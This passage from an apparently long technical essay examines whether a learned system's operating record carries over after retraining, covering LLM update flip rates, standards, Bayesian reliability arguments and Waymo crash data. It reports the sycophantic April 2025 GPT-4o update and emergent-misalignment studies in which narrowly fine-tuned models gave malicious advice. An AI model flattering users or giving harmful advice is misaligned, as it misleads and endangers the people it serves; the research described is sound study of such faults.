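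These flip rates don't apply generally, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models could still both improve and get worse. On easier tests, most questions would show no change. Successive commercial models may also differ by much more than a round of fine-tuning. But a customer whose supplier replaces one with the next faces the same problem, because the record is for a version that is no longer running.

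Some of the changes would matter only to particular users. Llama 3.1 improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point drop in following instructions almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small deviations in format. A person might not notice these deviations, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

If developers could predict which inputs will flip, they could concentrate their retesting there. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested several candidate signals on six updates of open models, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' output probabilities. No signal was consistently the best. On one set of multiple-choice questions, ranking by low confidence placed a flipped question above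 an unflipped one 82–85% of the time when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This corrected some flipped answers but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Flip rates from these studies are not directly comparable, because Sheng and Lu divide flips by the inputs that the old model got right. The example above has a rate of 2.1% by their definition and 2% by Yan and colleagues'.

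### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flip rates are measured on questions with known answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that changed the model's manner in a way the company's tests didn't measure.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

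- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

No launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results than to the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring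 the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The earlier version had therefore been used very heavily, but this gave no protection against a fault that the update introduced. User ratings, the closest thing to a failure log, were also misleading. OpenAI thinks they can favour agreeable answers, so a flattering reply could be recorded as a success.

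A log kept under the model's name would have mixed records from different versions. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, and it didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The change to the system prompt created another version, since the prompt is part of what surrounds the trained parameters. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely, and add tests for sycophancy. Those tests should catch the same fault next time, but the next update may change something else that nobody thought to test.

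### Narrow training, broad effects

Retraining a model on one subject can change its behavior on others, so an assessor who retests only the subject of the new training data can miss serious failures. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

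In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment in eight more fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested each copy on 44 general prompts, including one that asked what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another model to check whether the replies showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

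Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced a misaligned model in every case, and fine-tuning on correct answers never did, so the content of the training data caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. One model, trained on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. When correct and incorrect answers were mixed, 25% incorrect was enough to cause mild misalignment with health advice, and 75% with code.

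Restricting which parameters may change doesn't solve the problem either. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reduced fine-tuning to a very small adjustment of a single table of parameters. An engineer could list every number this adjustment changes and still not know which behaviour it affects.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on risky financial advice, reckless sports advice and bad medical advice, with ordinary chat data mixed in. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18% (plus or minus 8), and the researchers credit the chat data with suppressing it in the others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination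 did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did.

Routine retraining on sound data is unlikely to produce a malicious model, but fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training data. If a model has been fine-tuned on code, an assessor can't assume that its record in medical conversations still holds.

The effect was also easy to reverse, which again shows that a little training can change behaviour broadly. Wang and colleagues retrained a model misaligned by insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An assessor who checked only general conduct could have passed the second model while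 part of the original fault remained.

Their work is also a first step towards a substitute for the missing changelog. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns, some of which people can interpret, and compared the patterns before and after fine-tuning. A pattern associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the score on the 44 prompts was still 0%. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. An engineer checking a routine update would have to find an unknown fault among millions of patterns.

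### A gate for new versions

If developers can't trace the effects of retraining, they can compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. Qin and colleagues measured how well this works for a simulated two-armed robot that has to put a peg in a hole. After each round of training, they ran the current version and the candidate through 30 fresh attempts each, and accepted the candidate if its average score was no more than 10% below the current version's.

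To test the gate, the researchers damaged 12 candidates by adding random noise to their parameters. The gate rejected all 12, which is unsurprising because they had chosen enough noise to lower the score by well over 10%. It also rejected 22.5% of the candidates they had not damaged. That rate was zero in two of the four runs, and 40% and 50% in the other two. The experiment didn't establish whether each of these rejected candidates was sound or had got worse during ordinary training.

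The alternative was to release every candidate and restore the previous version if the score fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught nine of the 12 damaged versions but missed all three in one run. By design, it also does not catch any decline smaller than 15%.

Both methods detect only large changes. Thirty attempts are far too few to show that a safety component is reliable. Even if a robot completed all 30, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of about 10% on its failure probability at 95% confidence. A stricter gate needs many more attempts, or it will reject even more candidates that are sound because of chance variation. Passing such a gate is a good reason to start using a version carefully, but it doesn't replace the old version's accumulated hours.

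### What the rules require after a change

The older safety standards let a supplier keep any evidence that a modification doesn't affect, but it is hard to show that retraining a network leaves any of the evidence unaffected. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) therefore accept a proven-in-use argument for a learned component only if the software binary and the processor chip stay exactly the same. In their comparison of five approaches, this is one of the cheapest but the only one that forbids retraining.

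Their main alternative is to put a conventional safety monitor around the learned component. If the monitor is independent and can detect every dangerous output, the safety case no longer depends on the network, and retraining requires only a test that the parts still work together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar design, in which a simple verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that the learned one can no longer be trusted. This is probably the best way to combine frequent retraining with a stable safety argument, but it covers only the dangers that the monitor can detect, as does the backup subsystem that Zhao and colleagues suggested for driverless cars.

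Newer documents deal with learned components directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument that includes the training data and the development of the model. It also covers the operating phase, when the manufacturer monitors the system and may have to change it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The manufacturer has to keep that case valid as the product changes and track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao note that UL 4600 explicitly encourages operational evidence (*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 2026).

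Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise some future changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the intended modifications, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let the maker of an image-reading program retrain it on pictures from a new scanner, provided the new version meets stated accuracy targets on a fixed test set. The maker can release such a version without another submission, but a change outside the plan may need a new review.

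These plans are a sensible answer to frequent retraining because they require the manufacturer to set the acceptance test before seeing the results, but their value depends on that test. A small sample can establish little, as Qin and colleagues' gate shows, and the GPT-4o update passed its tests because none of them measured what had changed. A plan is much easier to write for a device that reads one kind of scan than for a chatbot, because the device's manufacturer can list the outputs that matter.

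Aviation authorities have been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval, but not those that keep learning in service. The FAA's AI safety roadmap, also from 2024, separates "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A fixed model fits the existing approval system, in which an aircraft has a defined design, but retraining the model changes that design, regardless of how well the earlier version performed in service.

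None of these approaches gives a formula for how much of the old record counts as evidence for the new version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the usual practice as "all-or-nothing", meaning that assessors either reuse all of the old evidence or discard it.

### The cost of freezing a model

A developer can protect the record by not retraining the model. The version then stays the same and keeps accumulating failure-free hours, but the consequences of its known faults accumulate too. For example, if the pedestrian detector misses people in yellow coats, every copy will keep missing them.

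Sometimes the operator can manage a known fault without changing the network. Keeping the car away from roadworks and out of heavy rain would avoid many people in yellow coats, but would make the car less useful. A second detector based on radar might catch the people whom the first one misses. Such measures are new software and need their own evidence, but engineers can analyse their effects in the ordinary way, and the network's parameters don't change. If nobody can contain the fault and it could kill someone, the developer has to retrain or withdraw the system rather than keep it in use to preserve its record.

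A model's operational profile can also change while the model stays frozen. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suppose that an unchanged automated car in one city meets adverse situations 14% of the time in winter and 9% in summer. If the car failed in 1% of adverse situations and 0.01% of the others, its failure probability would be about 1 in 1,000 in summer and 1.5 in 1,000 in winter. A record collected only in summer would understate the winter risk by a third.

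Seasonal changes recur, so a full year's record can cover them. Other changes are permanent, as when a city introduces new road markings or electric scooters become popular. The frozen model's record then describes conditions that are becoming less common, and the model's failure rate may rise even though the software has not changed. Restoring an older version has the same weakness because, as Qin and colleagues point out, its parameters may no longer suit an environment that has drifted since they were trained.

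Most developers will choose something between a permanent freeze and constant retraining, and the interval between releases then limits how low a failure rate the record can support. Suppose that 10,000 units run day and night and receive a new version every 30 days. Each version collects at most 7.2 million hours, which supports an upper bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour at 95% confidence if nothing fails. If only the current version's hours count, that bound would be no lower after ten years of operation. With one release a year, it would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A developer can therefore support a much stricter claim by combining improvements into fewer releases, as long as the faults that remain in the meantime are tolerable.

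Customers who reach a model through its vendor's servers may not have this choice. Xu and Wu note that vendors retire commercial language models on published schedules, after which customers must move to a successor or lose access. A customer who needs to keep one version for years has to obtain the parameters and run the model without the vendor, or get a contract that guarantees continued access to that exact version.

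## How much of an old version's record can a new version inherit?

It is hard to justify either discarding an old version's record entirely or counting it in full. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, read IEC 61508 as accepting only a record from an identical system in identical conditions, and write that this could reasonably be called "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. Applicants who add up hours over many versions make the opposite mistake. Aghazadeh Chakherlou's doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024), points out that the guidelines that accept old evidence don't specify how much weight to give it.

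An assessor can set the weight according to how sure they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has a 97% chance of passing its next n demands, as in the earlier example of a possibly fault-free program, and the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse. If the two beliefs are independent, the new version has at least a 92% chance (0.95 × 0.97) of passing n demands. This is a minimum because it assumes that a worse version would certainly fail.

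Independence here means that the chance of "no worse" is the same however good the old version is. That is doubtful, because an excellent version is harder to match than a mediocre one. If the old version has no faults, a new version with a single fault is worse. In the worst case, the 5% doubt falls entirely on cases where the old version would have passed. The assessor must then subtract instead of multiplying, which gives 97% − 5% = 92%.

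The two results differ by only 0.15 percentage points, so the dependence seems to matter little here. With weaker beliefs of 80% and 70%, it lowers the minimum from 56% to 50%. The problem becomes much more serious as the old version's record grows, because a very long clean record suggests that the old version is excellent, which is when the new one is most likely to be worse.

### Replacing a system with a better one

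Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, were the first to use conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from two systems. They had in mind cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with a new one for the same job. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The method then finds the highest expected probability of failure for the new system that is consistent with these beliefs and its own clean tests:

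| Clean demands on the new system | Highest expected pfd | The same, if the old system also has a 50% chance of being fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00004 |

The middle column never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes. This is because the assessor has not stated a belief that the old system is any better than that, and a new system that is "no worse" may be only as good as the old one. After 10,000 demands without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge would expect a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, so here the cautious method gives a worse answer than ignoring the old system. The assessor can fix this by justifying a belief that the old system may be much better than the stated limit, as the last column shows.

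Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic rather than cautious, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

Suppose the old system is equally likely to be fault-free or to fail once in 100 demands, and the new one then passes 1,000 demands. A system that fails once in 100 would almost certainly have failed by then, so the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of about 4 in 10 million. But the shortcut leaves out the possibility that the new system is better than a bad predecessor and still not good. For example, the new system might be fault-free if the old one was, but fail once in 1,000 demands if the old one failed once in 100. It would then be no worse than the old system in either case. A system that fails once in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing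 the tests, so the expected failure probability after passing is about 2.7 in 10,000, some 600 times higher than the shortcut gives.

### Old miles and new miles

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues used a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to pairs of failure rates, one before a change and one after it. They applied the same theorem to both a new version of the car and an unchanged car in a new city.

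As in their single-version example, the assessor is 90% confident that the old version meets a goal a hundred times better than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that the new one is at least as safe as a human driver. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support that claim for itself. The miles that the new version must then drive without a fatality depend heavily on the belief that it is no worse:

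- none, if the assessor is certain
- 19 million, if the assessor is 99% sure
- 170 million, if the assessor is 80% sure

If the assessor is certain that the new version is better than the old one, the old version's miles count in full. If the assessor is only 80% confident of this, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though it is probably better. This happens because the assessor's 90% belief applies only to the old version. If separate evidence supports the same belief about the new version, the assessor can ignore the old miles and require 69 million miles from the new version.

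The calculation also goes wrong when the old record becomes very long. Their formula gives these levels of confidence in the new version before it has driven a single mile:

| Old version's miles without a fatality | 99% sure that the new version is no worse | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 70% |
| 69 million | 94% | 74% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 76% |
| 10 billion | 97% | 54% |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

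The worst prior contains three possibilities: both versions meet the goal, both just miss the required safety, or the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses. The first billion miles make it very unlikely that both versions miss. Further clean miles then favour an almost perfect old version over one that merely meets the goal, and under this prior an almost perfect old version always has an inadequate successor.

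No sensible engineer believes that, but nothing the assessor stated rules it out. Salako and colleagues advise an assessor who gets such a result to check whether the evidence supports another belief that would exclude it. They also warn against choosing whichever formal belief gives the most favourable answer.

### No worse, however good the old version was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, supply such a belief, which they call "unconditional improvement". The assessor must be, say, 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure probability. The opening calculation needed this independence. A long clean record can no longer reduce the 99%, so confidence in the new version keeps rising as the old record grows.

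Their theorem gives the limit that it approaches. If φ is the belief in "no worse", ε is the developers' goal, p is the failure probability to be claimed and the new version has passed n demands, then

confidence = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the formula for a single version, with φ in place of the assessor's initial confidence that the version meets its goal. Suppose that initial confidence is 90% for both versions, φ is 99%, the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 demands and the claim is 1 in 1,000:

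| Clean demands on the new version | Confidence without the old record | Limit with a very long old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The old version's record helps most while the new version has little operating history of its own. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, found the same for programs that may be fault-free.

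Some changes justify a claim of improvement however reliable the old version was. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop a dangerous action, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed. Its probability of failure is then a sum over fewer inputs, so it can't be higher than the old system's. The monitor itself could still do harm, and past projects give some idea of how often that happens.

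Retraining rarely fits this description, because it corrects some answers and spoils others. Suppose it spoils 1 answer in 100,000. If the old network failed on 1 demand in 10, correcting even a small share of those failures makes the new network better overall. If the old network failed on 1 demand in a million, the new one fails about ten times as often. The probability that the new network is no worse therefore depends on how reliable the old one was, so the assessor can justify only the weaker belief, with its strange results.

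A conventional monitor around the network doesn't fully solve this either. Zhao and colleagues note that a significant update changes the probabilities of both the failures the safety subsystem can handle and those it can't. A retrained network could make half as many mistakes as before but more of the kind the monitor misses.

### From winter to summer

The latest work in this line is the August 2026 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Their unchanged city car has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. They count exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and treat each scenario as a demand. The assessor states three beliefs:

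- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 winter scenario in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that the car is no worse in summer than in winter.

The third belief is based on the fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, although the paper gives no formula for deriving 90% from that difference. The claim to support is that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000.

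With 500 failure-free winter scenarios and none from summer, confidence in the claim is slightly above the initial 80%. According to the paper, 200 failure-free summer scenarios give 84.4% confidence on their own and about 89.9% when combined with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter scenarios add little. By the paper's estimate, the first 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, so an old (winter) scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a new (summer) one.

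The paper omits its proof, and the two confidence figures look too high. The theorem that Salako and colleagues published for beliefs of this kind leads to the following prior:

| Chance | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Almost zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |

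This prior satisfies all three beliefs. After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, it gives 84.7% confidence, so 89.9% can't be the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs. Without the winter scenarios, it gives 82.7%. The published figures may depend on a further assumption the paper doesn't state. The exchange rate changes less, since under this prior 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones.

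At either rate, most of the new operation is still necessary. An assessor with an 80% initial belief and no winter record needs about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence in the claim. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios reduce this to about 1,600. Under the prior in the table, no winter record could reduce it below about 1,470, and a winter record longer than about 2,200 scenarios starts to lower confidence again, because the 2026 paper doesn't assume unconditional improvement. The 80% initial belief reduces the requirement far more than the winter record does, since the zero-failure rule alone would require 3,000 scenarios.

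The example also moves from winter testing to summer driving, which is the easier direction. A company that tested in summer and wants to drive in winter can't argue that the new conditions are no worse. Even from winter to summer, a smaller share of adverse scenarios isn't enough if the car fails more often in some of the other scenarios. For example, summer may bring more cyclists, whom the analysts may not have classed as adverse.

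Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count a new city, a software update or a retrained model as a change of context, but they analyse only a change in driving conditions and leave changes to the car's software for future work. Their method would also cover a move to another city if the assessor could justify the same kind of beliefs about it. The algebra would be the same for a retrained model, and Littlewood and colleagues had already pointed out that results for two systems in one environment have exact counterparts for one system in two environments. But comparing weather and traffic statistics provides no evidence about how retraining has changed a network.

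Frequent retraining adds another difficulty because doubts about each update accumulate. If an assessor is 95% sure that each update is no worse than the version before it, and the updates are independent, the chance that all of the last ten were no worse is only 60%. Under the worst dependence between updates, it is 50%. At 99% per update, it is about 90% in either case. The 2022 paper on unconditional improvement leaves evidence from a series of changes to future work. A researcher who has worked on these methods wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that "strong claims remain hard to prove" even when the methods allow for changes.

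### What could show that a retrained model is no worse?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence that a new version was no worse than the old one. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to harm it. In the opening calculation, that would leave the new version with a guaranteed chance of only 48%. A developer who wants 95% or 99% for a retrained model needs evidence about that model itself.

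The easiest way to gather evidence about a new version is replay, in which developers run it on logged inputs. Suppose a company has images from 300,000 encounters with pedestrians, drawn at random from normal use, with a reliable label for each. Replay suits a detector because its output doesn't change what the logged images contain. If the retrained detector gets every encounter right, the zero-failure rule supports a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per encounter, at 95% confidence. The new version then has its own record on the old inputs, so it doesn't need to inherit the old version's.

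This works only if the encounters had no influence on the retraining. Developers often retrain a model because of failures in the log, and the new version will naturally do well on the cases they set out to fix. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* makes this objection to estimating the reliability of modified software from old test cases, and recommends random inputs from operation instead. A company could keep part of its log away from the developers, but that part becomes less independent each time they revise a model after seeing its results there.

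Replay gives much weaker evidence for components that act. Suppose the old driving software stayed in its lane and the new version would have moved left. The log contains no images from the left lane, and it can't show whether the driver behind would have braked. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which Schwall and colleagues filled a similar gap by simulation. The result depends on the simulated drivers, as it did for the safety monitor's interventions. The log also contains only the situations the old version got into, and a new version that drives faster or leaves smaller gaps will get into others.

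Running the new version silently beside the old one, in shadow mode, avoids some of these problems. The live inputs reflect current roads and weather, and they are new, so the developers can't have trained on them. Analysts also need to judge only the cases where the two versions' outputs differ, because where the outputs match, the new version is no worse, even if both are wrong.

Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 of a million demands, and analysts find that the new one was right in 70 of these cases, the old one in 20 and neither in 10. The new version made 50 fewer errors, which is good evidence that it is better on average. But some of its 20 new errors may be more dangerous than the 70 it corrected, so the analysts have to compare the severity of the errors as well as their number.

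If the old version is very reliable, silent running may produce no errors to compare. If neither version makes an error in a million demands, analysts can conclude only that the new one fails at most 3 times in a million, at 95% confidence. If the old version fails once in 100 million demands, the new one could be 300 times worse and still be within that limit. Silent running also shares replay's main weakness, which is that the new version's choices never affect the traffic around it. This matters less for a component that predicts other drivers' movements, because analysts can compare its predictions with what those drivers did next, as long as the car's response didn't change what they did.

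Developers can observe the effects of a new version's actions only after releasing it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes deploying in stages. The inherited record can help to justify the first stage, when that record is most valuable. Cars still running the old version provide a comparison under the same weather and traffic, so developers are less likely to mistake the effect of a change of season for an effect of retraining.

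An early stage can quickly reveal that a version is much worse, but not that it is slightly worse. If the old version has a serious failure about once in a million miles and the new one fails twice as often, the new one still has a 37% chance of completing its first 500,000 miles without a failure.

A developer could use these methods together and check after each release whether the new version was in fact no worse than the old one. Under the rule for past successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), the developer would need 18 such updates without an exception to justify a 95% belief that the next will be no worse, and 98 to justify 99%. A company that retrains every month could reach 18 in a year and a half, but each version would have been in use for only a month, which is probably too short to confirm that it was as safe as the one before.

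## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said the total had passed 300 million, according to Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026). Waymo also publishes its crash and mileage data, so outsiders can check its calculations. Its record is therefore probably the best test so far of what operating history can establish about a learned system.

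### Matching human drivers on the same streets

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For its own cars, it uses the crash reports that it has to send to NHTSA. It counts a crash whoever was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside its car. The main outcomes overlap:

- an injury crash, in which somebody reports any injury
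- an airbag crash, in which an airbag goes off in any of the vehicles
- a serious crash, in which the police record an incapacitating injury or a death

The human figures come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, so they leave out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving there, the fair benchmark is 5.

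Waymo's crash rate counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash with two crashed vehicles, whereas a Waymo car usually collides with someone outside its fleet, which adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as bad, relative to human drivers, as they are.

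These are the results up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

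The intervals can be calculated from the counts if the human rate is treated as exact. This assumption has little effect on them, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities and nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller total.

Waymo's cars do best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They do worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Those 88 are nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

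Waymo's cars have fairly consistently crashed less often than human drivers. A peer-reviewed study of their first 56.7 million miles, which Waymo summarises, found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries and 82% fewer with injuries to cyclists. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found a smaller gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles and 4.06 for human drivers. The study's rate for Waymo is nearly twice the company's own figure for injury crashes, so the study probably counted many milder crashes.

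### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported serious or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably slightly understate its cars' advantage.

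Empty cars are harder to deal with. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt, so empty robotaxis can have fewer injury crashes without driving any better. Waymo responds that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good defence of the overall result, but empty cars may still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

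The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less certain because there were only three such crashes, and three more would lower it to 90%. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

On the surface streets where Waymo operates, its cars have been much less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injures someone, and none of these problems comes close to explaining the whole difference.

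### Deaths: the sum from 2016

Because deaths are so rare, a low death rate takes much more driving to demonstrate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that showing a car matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 275 million miles without a death, consistent with the 3/λ rule. In their example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

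Waymo now drives far more than that hypothetical fleet. It had covered over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it drove about 50 million between April and June. At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

The national death rate has changed a little since 2016. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 is 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. Waymo had passed that by June, but the calculation applies only to a record without deaths. News reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

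Neither account suggests that the software caused the death, but Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so a matching sum for deaths has to include them too. This is what the record supports:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles, 95% confidence | Miles needed to match a rate of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million |
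| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million |

At the rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles would result in about 3.3 deaths on average. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 37% chance of two or fewer deaths, so two fatal crashes are very weak evidence of whether the fleet is safer or less safe.

The national rate isn't an ideal benchmark for Waymo, since it includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts deaths, and counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes instead would give a higher human rate and reduce the miles needed. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths and doesn't report them separately.

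Serious crashes are much more informative than deaths because the rate for human drivers is about 18 times the national death rate. Over the same 271.3 million miles, human rates would produce about 3 deaths and 58 serious crashes. A car with 95% fewer serious crashes can reasonably be expected to kill fewer people too, but this assumes that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for human and automated drivers.

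Waymo supports that assumption with a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulation covers only crashes that people had, it leaves out any kind that only a driverless car would have.

### Entering closed freeway lanes

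Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, as James (2025), in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*, reported. Within a year, California had banned them from its freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account of the spring events, and press reports of the November recall give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
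|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Restrictions on freeway driving, then measures to improve awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Further restrictions, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November |
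| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, California | California's ban, a nationwide pause and a recall |

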